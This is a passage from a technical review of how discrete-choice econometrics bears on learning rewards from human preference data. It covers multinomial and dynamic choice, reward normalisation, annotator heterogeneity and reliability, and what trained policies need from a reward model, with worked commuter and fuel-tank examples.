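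The labels are therefore informative only when they are inconsistent as measurements of reward. The theorem assumes that the researcher already knows the scores, which real labels don't supply. Someone also has to decide how many reward units "slightly better" is worth. Most prompts in the training data had only one pair of responses, and one pair can't determine a scale. The practical method therefore uses a network to predict each prompt's scale from its features, and limits the predicted scale to between one half and two.

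A language model trained with this method and a correction for response length beat one trained with ordinary direct preference optimisation in 68% of comparisons on 400 prompts and 65% on 800, as judged by a reward model. The length correction may account for some of that gain, so these win rates don't show that the network recovered the noise scale.

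## Whether the results carry over to many options and to demonstrations

Nearly all the results so far concern a single choice between two options. Real commuters may also have a train and a second bus line, and annotators sometimes pick the best of several responses. People who demonstrate a task, such as drivers whose trips a developer records, choose repeatedly, and each choice affects what they can do next. With many options, assuming that the errors have a zero median is not enough to recover the weights from people's first choices. When people choose repeatedly, they also take their own future errors into account, which makes it harder to recover the weights without knowing the error distribution.

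### Scoring a choice among many

Manski's original 1975 estimator allowed any number of options. For each candidate b, it ranks the options by index and awards more points the higher the chosen option ranks. Fox (2007), in *Semiparametric estimation of multinomial discrete-choice models using a subset of choices*, split the ranking into pairs. If a commuter takes the train when a car and a bus are also available, that choice counts as two comparisons, train over car and train over bus. A candidate earns a point for each comparison it predicts correctly:

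S(b) = Σ 1(i chose j)·1(xⱼ′b > xₖ′b),

where the sum runs over commuters i and ordered pairs of different options j and k. The choice doesn't show whether the car or the bus came second, so that pair earns nothing. Because the score works pair by pair, a researcher can also use only some of the options, which helps when there are thousands.

The score peaks at the true weights only if, in each pair of options, the one with the higher systematic utility is chosen more often. With two options, a zero median guarantees this. With more, how often an option is chosen also depends on which other options compete with it. *Moment Inequalities for Multinomial Choice with Fixed Effects* (Pakes and Porter, 2019) explains that Fox showed exchangeability is enough. This condition, which is weaker than Manski's independent draws, requires that swapping the errors of any two options leave the joint distribution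 of all the errors unchanged.

Suppose the car has a higher systematic utility than the train, but a commuter's errors lead them to choose the train. If the car's and train's errors were swapped, the car would have the train's original error plus a higher systematic utility, so the commuter would choose the car. Every set of errors that leads to the train therefore has an equally likely counterpart that leads to the car, so the car must be chosen at least as often.

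Exchangeability still allows errors to be more spread out for some commuters than for others. Amemiya reports in *Advanced Econometrics* that Manski's estimator did fairly well in a simulation with five options, four unknown weights and 400 observations. But the simulated choices came from a multinomial logit, whose errors are exchangeable, so the simulation didn't test the estimator on errors that aren't.

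### Two nearly identical buses

Exchangeability fails when some options are more alike than others. Suppose two bus lines run the same route at the same time and price, so anything that draws a commuter to one draws them equally to the other. Driving saves 15 minutes and costs $7 more. With the earlier weights and logistic errors, 38% of commuters drive and 31% take each bus line. Driving is the most popular option even though it has the lowest systematic utility.

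When the car saves 15 minutes, people choose it as often as each bus line if it costs $7.39 more. A planner who took that as the point of indifference would value time at about $29.50 an hour instead of $24. A separate constant for the car would absorb the error if every route had two bus lines, but not if some had one. The multinomial logit has the same problem, because its independent Gumbel errors are exchangeable too. In reward learning, if annotators pick the best of three responses and two are near-copies, the third can be chosen most often even if most annotators like it least.

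Complete rankings solve this problem. In the example, 62% of commuters would rank each bus line above the car, so the majority favours the better option in every pair. Yan and Yoo (2019), in *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data*, extend Fox's score to rankings and prove that, when people rank every option, it is enough for each pair's error difference to have a median of zero. Ranking four responses also provides six comparisons, instead of the three provided by picking the best. The estimates still converge at the cube-root rate unless the researcher smooths the score. If people rank only their top few options, exchangeability is still needed, because the data don't show how someone compares two options when they rank neither.

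Pakes and Porter instead compare the same people at two dates. If the car's index rises by more than any other option's, any errors that would have led someone to choose the car at the first date would also lead them to choose it at the second. The share who drive therefore can't fall, provided the errors have the same joint distribution at both dates. The errors can be correlated across options in any way. With enough variation in the features, such comparisons identify the weights up to scale. Pakes and Porter also prove that, in this setting, the natural extension of maximum score need not peak at the true weights when there are more than two options.

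### Choices with consequences

Econometricians use dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from choices over time. Machine-learning researchers call the same task inverse reinforcement learning, where they infer a reward function from demonstrations. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

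In each period, a person in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) plus an error e(a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). A reward one period later counts β times as much, where β is a discount factor below 1. Apart from the current error, the value of an action is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a)·V(s′),

where V(s) is the average, over the errors, of the highest Q(s,a) + e(a) available in state s. The person takes the action with the highest Q + e. This is a random utility model with Q in place of systematic utility.

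If the errors are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero and a scale of 1, the probability of each action and the value of each state are

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′))

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a′)).

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the same two formulas but derives them without assuming choice errors. It assumes that people maximise their reward plus the entropy of their behaviour, −Σ π(a|s)·log π(a|s), which measures how unpredictable their actions are. Rawat and Rust show why the two approaches agree. With Gumbel errors, the average error of an action when someone takes it is −log π(a|s). For an action taken 1% of the time, this average is 4.6. It is high because people take such an action only when something unobserved strongly favours it. Averaging over all actions, weighted by how often people take each one, gives the entropy. The entropy bonus therefore equals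 what people in the econometric model gain by responding to circumstances the observer can't see. A different error distribution would give a different bonus, so researchers who use the maximum-entropy method are in effect assuming Gumbel errors.

### Why rewards need a reference action

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that choices don't determine the rewards, even if the error distribution, the discount factor and the transition probabilities are known. With two actions and K states, there are 2K rewards to recover from only K choice probabilities. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming the reward of one reference action in every state, often setting it to zero.

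Suppose a commuter decides each evening whether to fill the car's tank, which counts as full only on the following day. Filling up is a nuisance worth −2, a full tank gives peace of mind worth 3, and β is 0.9. An analyst who doesn't know these values assumes that not filling up is worth zero whether or not the tank is full.

| State and action | True reward | Reward the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|
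| Tank not full, don't fill | 0 | 0 |
| Tank not full, fill | −2 | 0.7 |
| Tank full, don't fill | 3 | 0 |
| Tank full, fill | 1 | 0.7 |

The true advantage of filling up is 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so with Gumbel errors the commuter fills up on 67% of evenings. The inferred rewards imply the same 67%, but they make filling up look like a pleasure. In general, for any function h of the state, replacing r(s,a) with

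r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a)·h(s′) − h(s)

leaves behaviour unchanged. Here h is 3 for a full tank and zero otherwise.

In a one-off choice, fixing one option's utility is harmless because only differences matter. Rawat and Rust call the same step "far from innocuous" in a dynamic model. *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models* (Norets and Tang, 2014) shows that it does not affect predictions if a policy adds known amounts to the rewards and leaves the transitions unchanged. For example, if a discount adds 0.5 to the reward for filling up, the rewards in both columns of the table give the correct prediction that the commuter will fill up on 77% of evenings. If instead the pump starts failing half the time, and the commuter finds out only on arrival, the true advantage of making the trip becomes 0.9 × ½ × 3 − 2 = −0.65. The commuter then makes the trip on 34% of evenings, but the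 inferred rewards still imply 67%.

Data from both situations would determine both the value of a full tank, f, and the nuisance of filling it, n. The two shares give 0.9f − n = 0.7 and 0.45f − n = −0.65, so f = 3 and n = 2. Norets and Tang suggest looking for people with the same preferences but different transitions, such as workers whose public and private pensions imply different future incomes.

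The two situations also have to differ enough. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) study firms that respond to their rivals. They find that when each rival affects profits separately, a tenfold reduction in the variation in rivals' behaviour requires roughly 100 times as much data. Similarly, if the pump failed 5% of the time instead of 50%, the change in the log odds would be a tenth as large, and the analyst would need about 100 times as many evenings to measure it with the same relative precision.

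### Why an unknown error distribution does more harm over time

An estimator for one-off choices can often ignore the error distribution or treat it as a by-product. In a dynamic model, people know they will respond to future errors, and Q includes the benefit they expect from doing so.

Suppose driving saves 15 minutes and costs $8 more than the bus, but commuters can cut the extra cost to $4 by buying a parking permit the evening before. In the earlier examples, 27% drive at $8 and 73% at $4. The permit is worth $4 to the 27% who would drive anyway and nothing to the 27% who take the bus either way. The remaining 46% switch to driving and gain between zero and $4. The average value of the permit is therefore between $1.08 and $2.92, and exactly $2 if the errors are logistic.

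Suppose half the commuters buy the permit at $1.50. If the median error in that decision is zero, the difference between the permit's value and its price must equal the nuisance of buying it in advance. Under logistic errors, the nuisance is $0.50. With an unknown distribution, the nuisance could be anything from −$0.42 to $1.42, so the planner can't tell whether buying a permit is unpleasant. Observing every price between $4 and $8 would remove this uncertainty.

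Decisions that remove an option are even harder to interpret. At a price of $6, being able to drive is worth $1.39 a day if errors are logistic, but $5.90 if the 12% who would pay more than $10 would pay $50 on average. To interpret a decision to sell the car, the planner would need to know how much that 12% would pay.

Norets and Tang use bounds like those on the permit. They assume that the errors have the same unknown distribution in every state and that there are finitely many observed states. The average error between two neighbouring choice probabilities must lie between the two corresponding cut-offs, so a linear program can check whether a set of rewards can explain the data.

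They applied the method to John Rust's 1987 model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, with mileage divided into 90 intervals. They simulated choices with Gumbel errors and fixed the reward for replacing an engine. When they assumed that maintenance costs rise linearly with mileage, the identified set included cost parameters five times as large as the true ones. Without that assumption, it included values more than 1,000 times too large or too small.

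Predicted behaviour was much less sensitive. Norets and Tang asked how often the manager would replace engines if mileage built up at a different rate. For most mileage levels, the range of possible answers was small compared with ordinary sampling error. This is probably in part because the rewards and the error distribution must together reproduce the observed choices, so mistakes in one partly offset mistakes in the other. But *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) uses a model of medical care and absence from work, which has more than two options. Relaxing the distributional assumption there increased the uncertainty about both the parameters and the predictions.

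### Recovering exact weights from continuous states

In *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2019) recover exact weights, up to scale, by assuming that states vary continuously and rewards are linear in known features. If 73% of people take an action in some state, the cut-off for the error there must be the 73rd percentile of the error distribution. The future gains from responding to errors are then averages over the same unknown percentile curve, evaluated at choice probabilities observed in the data. Both actions are available in every state, so the unobserved extremes of the distribution add the same amount to every future and cancel out.

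This gives an equation for the percentile curve that they can solve for any set of weights θ. The dynamic model then reduces to

P(Y = 1 | x) = F(m(x)′θ),

where F is the distribution function of the error difference and m(x) is a list of features adjusted for their expected future consequences. This is a single-index model, so the weighted average of slopes described earlier recovers θ at the root-n rate. The adjusted features need more variety than a single state variable can provide, which rules out Rust's bus engines, where everything depends on mileage.

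Buchholz and colleagues tested the estimator on samples of 4,000, with two true weights of 0.5. The table gives the average estimates over 150 simulations.

| Error distribution | Estimates with the distribution unknown | Logit estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.495 and 0.498 | 0.502 and 0.502 |
| Two peaks, first design | 0.498 and 0.491 | 0.215 and 0.193 |
| Two peaks, second design | 0.497 and 0.492 | 0.226 and 0.188 |

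This comparison makes the logit look worse than it is. Buchholz and colleagues gave their estimator the true scale of the weights, while the logit measured the weights relative to the spread of the errors, which was much larger in the designs with two peaks. The true ratio of the weights was 1, and the ratio of the logit's average weights was 1.11 in one design and 1.20 in the other. The reported standard deviations imply that the ratio from their estimator was typically off by about 0.3. With 4,000 observations, the logit may therefore estimate the trade-off more accurately, although more data wouldn't remove its bias.

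### Predictions that don't need a unique reward

Some questions have the same answer for every reward that fits the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the logarithm of the observed choice probability, log π(a|s), as a stand-in for the reward. With Gumbel errors, this stand-in reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. It differs from the true reward only by a function h of the kind described above. That function shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies is correct.

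In the example with the fuel tank, the stand-in reward is log 0.67, or −0.4, for filling up and log 0.33, or −1.1, for not filling up. With a discount factor of 0.9, this advantage of 0.7 every evening adds up to 7, so always filling up is worth 7 more than never doing so. The true rewards give the same difference for a commuter who starts without a full tank, because always filling up lowers the reward by 2 each evening, or 20 in total, and the full tanks that follow add 27.

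The result holds only for the original transitions and discount factor. Once the pump fails half the time, the full tanks are worth 13.5 in total and never filling up is better by 6.5, but under the stand-in reward, always filling up is still better by 7. The analyst can still use the stand-in reward to predict correctly how people would respond if an option were removed and the transitions stayed the same. To predict responses to changed transitions, the analyst needs a justified normalisation or data from a second environment. Liu and Lin note that even then, an analyst who knows the rewards only up to an added constant can predict a firm's best response to given rivals but not its absolute welfare.

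These newer methods still depend on assumptions about the error distribution. Van der Laan and colleagues let the rewards and transitions take almost any form, but assume Gumbel errors or the equivalent entropy bonus. Liu and Lin allow other distributions, as long as the researcher knows which one applies. Norets and Tang, and Buchholz and colleagues, leave the distribution unknown but require it to be the same in every state. If the commuter's errors were normal with the same standard deviation as the logistic, filling up on 67% of evenings would imply an advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.7. The difference in value between always and never filling up would then be 7.9 instead of 7.

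## Whether errors are alike across people and comparisons

A single-index estimator, like a logit, assumes the same link function for every comparison, while maximum score assumes only that the median error is zero. Which assumption is safer depends on how errors vary in practice. They may vary with the person judging or with the comparison, since two long answers about tax law are harder to judge than two short greetings.

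If harder comparisons are noisier, a single-index estimator wrongly treats the noise as weaker preferences, as it did when errors were more spread out on longer routes. Maximum score avoids this because it uses only the majority's choice.

Differences between people's errors cause fewer problems if everyone faces the same trade-offs. Suppose half of all commuters answer carefully and the other half hurriedly, with errors twice as spread out. At an index of 1, 68% of commuters drive, whatever the route. The link is then an average of two logistic curves, so a logit has the wrong shape, but single-index estimators still work. They stop working if the hurried commuters mostly live far from work, because the spread of the errors then depends on the minutes saved. The median error is zero in both cases.

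People may also value time differently. If the weight on a minute averages 0.2 across commuters, with a standard deviation of 0.1, these differences add an error with a standard deviation of 1.5 when driving saves 15 minutes and 3 when it saves 30. Adding a logistic error brings the total standard deviations to 2.35 and 3.51. An analyst who assumes that everyone has the same weights would see these differences as noise that grows with the minutes saved, which rules out a common link. The median error remains zero if the differences are symmetric around the average.

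### Commuters in Washington

Horowitz (1993) compared these possibilities in *Semiparametric Estimation of a Work-Trip Mode Choice Model*, using data on 842 people in the Washington, DC, area who travelled to work by car or public transit. Quantargo's *Horowitz (1993) Modal Choice Data* dates the sample to the late 1960s. The features are the number of cars in the household and the differences between transit and car in cost, time inside the vehicle and time outside it.

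| Model | How the spread of the errors can vary | Result of specification test |
|---|---|---|
| Probit, same weights for everyone | Not at all | Rejected |
| Single-index model | Only with the index | Rejected |
| Probit, weights that differ between people | With the features, by a set formula | Not rejected |
| Zero median, fitted by maximum score and its smoothed version | In any way | Not rejected |

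Both models that passed let the spread of the errors change with the features, as it would if commuters valued time or money differently. This is evidence against a common link, but weaker evidence for the median restriction, which assumes so little that it would be hard to reject with only 842 choices. The probit with varying weights also passed, so a researcher could account for the unequal spread and still assume normal errors.

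The Washington result is harder to interpret because people who enjoy driving are more likely to buy cars. The errors of commuters with several cars may therefore favour driving, and their median may not be zero. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018) also notes that time inside the vehicle had no significant effect in earlier estimates from these data, so the sample provides little information about the value of a faster journey. Gerfin could not reject an ordinary probit on the Swiss data about women's work, so the Washington result may not hold elsewhere.

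### Two choices by the same person

A planner who observes each commuter on two days can compare that person's choices across the days. Chamberlain (2010), in *Binary Response Models for Panel Data*, gives each person an index of x′b + c, where c is a personal effect, such as a liking for driving, that is the same on both days. The distribution of c can take any shape and depend on the features in any way, so the model allows for people who choose to live where the roads are fast because they like driving. The errors are independent between days and come from a distribution the researcher knows.

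Logistic errors are special in this model because the odds of driving are exp(x′b + c), so dividing one day's odds by the other's cancels c. Suppose the index is c on Monday and c + 1 on Tuesday. The table shows the share who drive on Tuesday among commuters who drive on exactly one of the two days. The normal errors have the same standard deviation as the logistic ones.

| Liking for driving, c | Logistic errors | Normal errors |
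|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 73% | 83% |

With logistic errors, the planner can infer the change in the index from the 73% without knowing anything about c. With normal errors, a share of 75% could come from a change of 1 among people who moderately like driving, or from a smaller change among people who like it a lot.

Chamberlain proves that when the features are bounded, as real times and prices are, only logistic errors guarantee identification. With any other distribution, a range of true weights cannot be distinguished from other weights using the choices, even with unlimited data and a known error distribution.

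The proof starts from the four possible patterns: driving on both days, on neither, only on Monday, or only on Tuesday. Each value of c gives these patterns certain probabilities, and a population with many values of c produces a weighted average of them. If the possible averages fill a solid region, a slight change in the utility weights moves the region but leaves an overlap, so a different mix of personal effects can reproduce the same shares. The region is flat only if the same linear equation links the four probabilities for every c. Letting c become very large and then very small removes driving on both days and driving on neither from the equation. The remaining equation requires the odds of driving at c + a to be a fixed multiple of the odds at c, where a is the change in the index. This is another form of Cauchy's functional equation, so the odds must be exponential and the errors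 logistic.

If a feature can take any value on the number line, the weights are identified up to scale for other error distributions too. Manski showed this in 1987 with a version of maximum score that uses only people who switch. Most of them drive on the day with the higher index. But by Chamberlain's second theorem, Fisher information is still zero unless the errors are logistic, so no estimator can reach the root-n rate. Jochmans and Magnac (2017), in *A note on sufficiency in binary panel models*, report that Manski's estimator converges at the cube-root rate and that smoothing helps, as it does with single choices.

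Manski's version lets the spread of errors differ between people, but requires each person's errors to have the same distribution on both days. It therefore doesn't help if Tuesday's comparison is harder than Monday's.

Neither theorem is evidence that real errors are logistic. The logistic assumption lets a researcher get a precise estimate by fitting a logit to people who switch, without knowing anything about their personal effects. With normal errors, the same data might be consistent with a range of weights, and the theorems don't establish how wide that range would be. Both theorems also allow the personal effect to depend on the features, which a developer can sometimes prevent. If c is an annotator's habit of picking the first response, showing the responses in random order makes c independent of the responses' features.

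### When annotators want different things

Randomising the order doesn't help when annotators have different values, for example when 80% of them mildly prefer response A to response B and 20% strongly prefer B.

| Group | Share of annotators | Reward of A minus reward of B | How often they choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 1 | 73% |
| Strong | 20% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.4 | 59% |

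A wins 59% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model puts it 0.34 ahead, although B's average reward is 0.4 higher. Maximum score would also rank A higher, because it follows the majority. The strong group almost never chooses A, so halving its dislike of A would raise A's share of wins by less than one percentage point, but it would give A the higher average reward.

The comparison of averages also assumes that both groups' errors have the same spread. A group's choices reveal its reward gap only relative to the spread of its own errors. If the strong group answers more carefully and its errors have half the spread, its gap is 3 in the mild group's units instead of 6, and A is better on average after all. Even a researcher who knew each group's choice probabilities exactly couldn't tell which response has the higher mean reward without knowing how the spreads compare.

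Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility can be lost by pooling users' choices when every user has the same noise. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and the log odds of a choice equal the utility gap times a constant, β. Suppose β = 5 and 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every pair then splits almost exactly evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but no method can identify the special response from a single comparison per user.

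In the worst case, the best achievable average utility is at least

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

times what any method can guarantee from such data, or 2.5 times when β is 5. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can do worse. Without a divergence penalty, it picks the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons, known as the Borda winner, and the loss can be larger than this bound but never more than its square, 6.4 in this case. When the policy must stay close to a reference model, the factor can grow exponentially with β. The reward model may fit some rarely compared responses badly, and the restriction can leave the policy choosing mainly among those. A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time, achieves the best possible guarantee in both cases. These are worst cases,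 so a typical dataset may lose much less.

Some developers would prefer to learn how values differ and train a separate model for each group. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show why one pairwise choice per person is not enough for this. If half the annotators have reward weights b and the other half −b, every pair splits 50/50 whatever b is, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

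Choices among three responses can distinguish these cases. Suppose half the annotators give three responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half −2, 0 and 2. With Gumbel errors, 12% choose the second response, compared with 33% if everyone is indifferent. If the rewards were twice as large, under 2% would choose it. Chidambaram and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that such choices, with enough variety in the features, identify the whole distribution of weights. They also give an algorithm that estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group and trains one language model per group.

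The theorem assumes a logit for each annotator, with equally noisy errors for every response. Suppose instead that everyone is indifferent, the middle response has no error, and the other two have independent, symmetric errors. Annotators choose the middle response only when both other errors are negative, which happens 25% of the time. Annotators still split evenly between any two responses, so an analyst who assumed a logit would wrongly infer that they disagree.

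### When annotators miss what matters

Annotators may agree about what makes a good response but not notice which one has it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with the equation

log odds of choosing response 1 = d + a·(r₁ − r₂),

where a is the attention that the comparison receives and d is a default tendency, such as picking the more confident answer. Both can differ between comparisons. Suppose 55% of annotators choose response 1, which is a log odds of 0.2. At least three accounts fit.

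| Explanation | Reward gap | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are about equally good | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Response 1 is much better, but few people notice | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Response 1 is worse, but sounds more confident | −1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choice probabilities exactly, so neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model resolves the ambiguity. If the defaults are all zero, the majority's choice is always the better response, but attention can still be adjusted to fit reward gaps of any size. The median restriction likewise identified only the ranking of options with no recorded features.

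A Bradley–Terry model can get even the ranking wrong. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, but annotators find it much easier to judge B against C than to judge the other pairs. A beats B 60% of the time (log odds of 0.4), A beats C 60% of the time (0.4), and B beats C 88% of the time (2). If each pair is equally common, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the model ranks B first. Following the majority in each pair would give the right order.

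Unequal attention can be detected in such data because it keeps the log odds around a loop of three responses from summing to zero. Xing looked for this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Deviations around these loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008).

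The departure from Bradley–Terry was small, and attention is only one possible cause. Xing notes that pooling different people and prompts can produce such loops, and that the platform chose which models to compare. The test also assumes a logistic link, and a different link shared across people and comparisons could produce loops.

### Annotators of unknown reliability

When a dataset records who made each judgement, a researcher can estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) models the log odds that annotator k chooses option 1 over option 2 as tₖ·(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the options' utilities and tₖ measures trust in the annotator. Trust is positive for a reliable annotator, zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who systematically picks the worse option. Earlier methods for ranking a fixed list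 of items from crowdworkers' judgements, such as Crowd-BT, also allow for people who reverse their answers.

When two annotators judge the same pairs, their choices determine their relative trust levels. If one prefers A to B 88% of the time and the other 73%, their log odds are about 2 and 1, so the first annotator's trust level is twice the second's. That ratio should be the same for every other pair. If it isn't, noise also depends on the comparison, or the two annotators want different things. Hosseini and colleagues prove that with enough overlap, the data determine the rewards and trust levels except for the scale and location of the rewards and one overall sign. The sign is undetermined because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust level leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

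Their training method chooses the sign that agrees with the majority of annotators. It starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every annotator. In simulations, it found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one adversary, but in none with one reliable annotator and three adversaries. The experiments used only simulated annotators who shared one true reward. Real annotators with unusual values could cause a worse problem. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority would get a negative t, so the method would reverse that person's votes and count them as support for the majority's view.

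### Asking the same people again

Repeated judgements of the same pair can distinguish inconsistency from disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers three explanations for an even split.

| Explanation | Two annotators disagree | One annotator gives different answers | Annotators abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
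| Two firm camps of equal size | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Single anonymous choices give only the first column. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the first column minus the second measures lasting disagreement between people, and that an option to abstain reveals how many have no preference. In the earlier example with a mild and a strong group, two annotators would disagree 49% of the time, but one annotator asked twice would give different answers only 32% of the time. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found that methods using reports of indifference or conflict also learned people's preferences faster in most of the cases it examined.

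Ranking responses by their mean reward takes more repetition. With d answers per person, we can estimate the averages across people of p, p², …, pᵈ, where p is a person's probability of choosing A. The mean reward gap depends on the average of log(p/(1 − p)), which no finite number of these averages determines exactly. Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number of times each person must repeat each task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in mean utility.

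That number can still be large when some preferences are strong. One of their estimators gives a person who chooses A in w of d answers a score of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − w)). In the example with the mild and strong groups, the average score would wrongly favour A until each annotator had judged the pair 33 times. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had fewer than three votes per user. Their theorem also assumes a logistic link with the same known noise for everyone, so repeated answers alone would not show whether the strong group cares more or is more consistent.

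Having one annotator judge the same pairs repeatedly could test for a common link without assuming its shape. Debreu's first condition requires that if A beats B more consistently than C beats D, then A beats C more consistently than B beats D. But distinguishing 70% from 60% by two standard errors takes about 180 judgements of each pair, and people who remember their earlier answers don't give independent ones. Pooling annotators would provide enough judgements, but disagreement between annotators could then violate the condition even if each person had one link for all their comparisons.

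Repeating a question under the same conditions also won't reveal a difference that annotators keep missing. To find it, a researcher would have to change how much they notice, for example by giving a random half of them more time or an expert's notes. Response times might help identify which pairs to check. If 55% of annotators preferred response 1 without the notes and 90% with them, the near-even split in the original data probably reflected a lack of attention. If the share stayed at 55%, the responses might be about equally good, or the notes might have missed the same thing.

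## How much of the reward a trained policy needs

Choices can leave undetermined a reward's scale, the sizes of the gaps between its values and sometimes even their order, but a developer may not need all of these to train a good policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for this. The data are good enough for a particular use if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result in that use.

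### Picking the best of several responses

The least demanding use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the model writes responses A, B and C equally often, and their rewards rank them in that order. With two samples, the developer ends up with C only if both samples are C, which happens 1/9 of the time. Neither sample is A 4/9 of the time. The developer therefore keeps A 56% of the time, B 33% and C 11%, however large the gaps between them are. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the general formula,

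P(keeping the response ranked k from the bottom) = F(k)ᴺ − F(k − 1)ᴺ,

where F(k) is the chance that a single sample ranks k or lower.

A wrong link does no harm here if the reward model still ranks responses in the right order, but it may not when annotators compare only some of the pairs. The order matters most among the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that the average true quality of the chosen response, at any N, depends only on how true quality varies with a response's percentile in the reward model's ranking. With 500 samples, the number Sun and colleagues used, the chosen response comes from the top 0.5% of scores about 92% of the time. A reward model that ranks ordinary responses well but misjudges the ones it scores highest can therefore give worse results as N grows.

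### A fixed penalty or a fixed budget

Training a policy against a divergence penalty of fixed strength τ requires knowing the scale of the reward as well. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's and τ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(2/0.5), or about 55. If the annotators had hurried and made errors twice as spread out, fitting a Bradley–Terry model would give a reward gap of 1, and training would multiply the odds by only about 7.4.

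A developer can avoid this problem by setting how far the policy may move from the reference model and adjusting τ until the policy has moved that far. For the hurried annotators, τ would be 0.25 and the odds would again rise by a factor of 55. Developers who tune τ by trial and error until the divergence looks right do much the same thing.

When the divergence from the reference model has a fixed limit, the best policy still depends on the relative sizes of the gaps in reward. The table shows the best policy for A, B and C when the reference model writes each a third of the time and the limit is 0.2.

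| A–B gap divided by B–C gap | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 42% | 7% |
| 0.61 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 62% | 27% | 12% |
| Very large | 64% | 18% | 18% |

Someone who knows only the order of the responses can't tell which of these rows applies. In the earlier example, where A beat B 70% of the time, B beat C 80% and A beat C 90%, any ratio between 0 and 1 was possible when the common link was unknown, and the logistic link gave 0.61. Training with the wrong ratio may not reduce the policy's reward much. If the true ratio is 1 and the developer trains as if it were 0.1, the policy's improvement in average reward over the reference model is 14% smaller than it could have been. The reverse mistake makes the improvement 11% smaller. These percentages could be different with more responses and a larger budget.

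### When outcomes are uncertain

A chatbot's answer reaches the user as written, but an AI agent that books a trip or runs a program often can't be sure what will happen. Suppose A, B and C are now outcomes, and the agent can take either B for certain or a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If C is worth 0, B is worth 1 and A is worth 1 + r, the gamble is worth 0.7 × (1 + r), which is more than 1 when r is above 0.43. The logistic link gives a ratio r of 0.61, so the agent should gamble. But another link can fit the same choices with a ratio of 0.1, in which case the agent should take B.

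*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that the best policy can be impossible to determine even if the developer has narrowed the link down to two candidates. If the link is known and its slope never falls below some positive minimum, the paper shows how to turn comparisons into rewards that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can use, without any additional interaction with the environment. The number of human comparisons in the paper's guarantee grows with the inverse square of that minimum slope. Under the logistic link, the slope at a gap of 6 is about a hundredth of the slope at zero, so including gaps that large would multiply the number of comparisons by about 10,000.

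Skalse and colleagues show that in an environment with chance events, even a perfect ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine the best policy, so more consistent annotators would not help. They also show that comparisons with logistic noise reveal how much better one outcome is than another, but warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Asking people about gambles is another way to learn the gaps. If most annotators prefer the gamble to B when its chance of A is above 62%, and prefer B when it is below, then 0.62 × (1 + r) = 1 and r is about 0.61. The errors need only have a zero median, because r is now calculated from the annotators' switching point instead of the link. The method also requires people to value gambles by their average utility. Skalse and colleagues confirm that if people do this, their preferences between gambles determine the total reward of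 each course of events up to scale and an added constant.

### Turning the policy into an index

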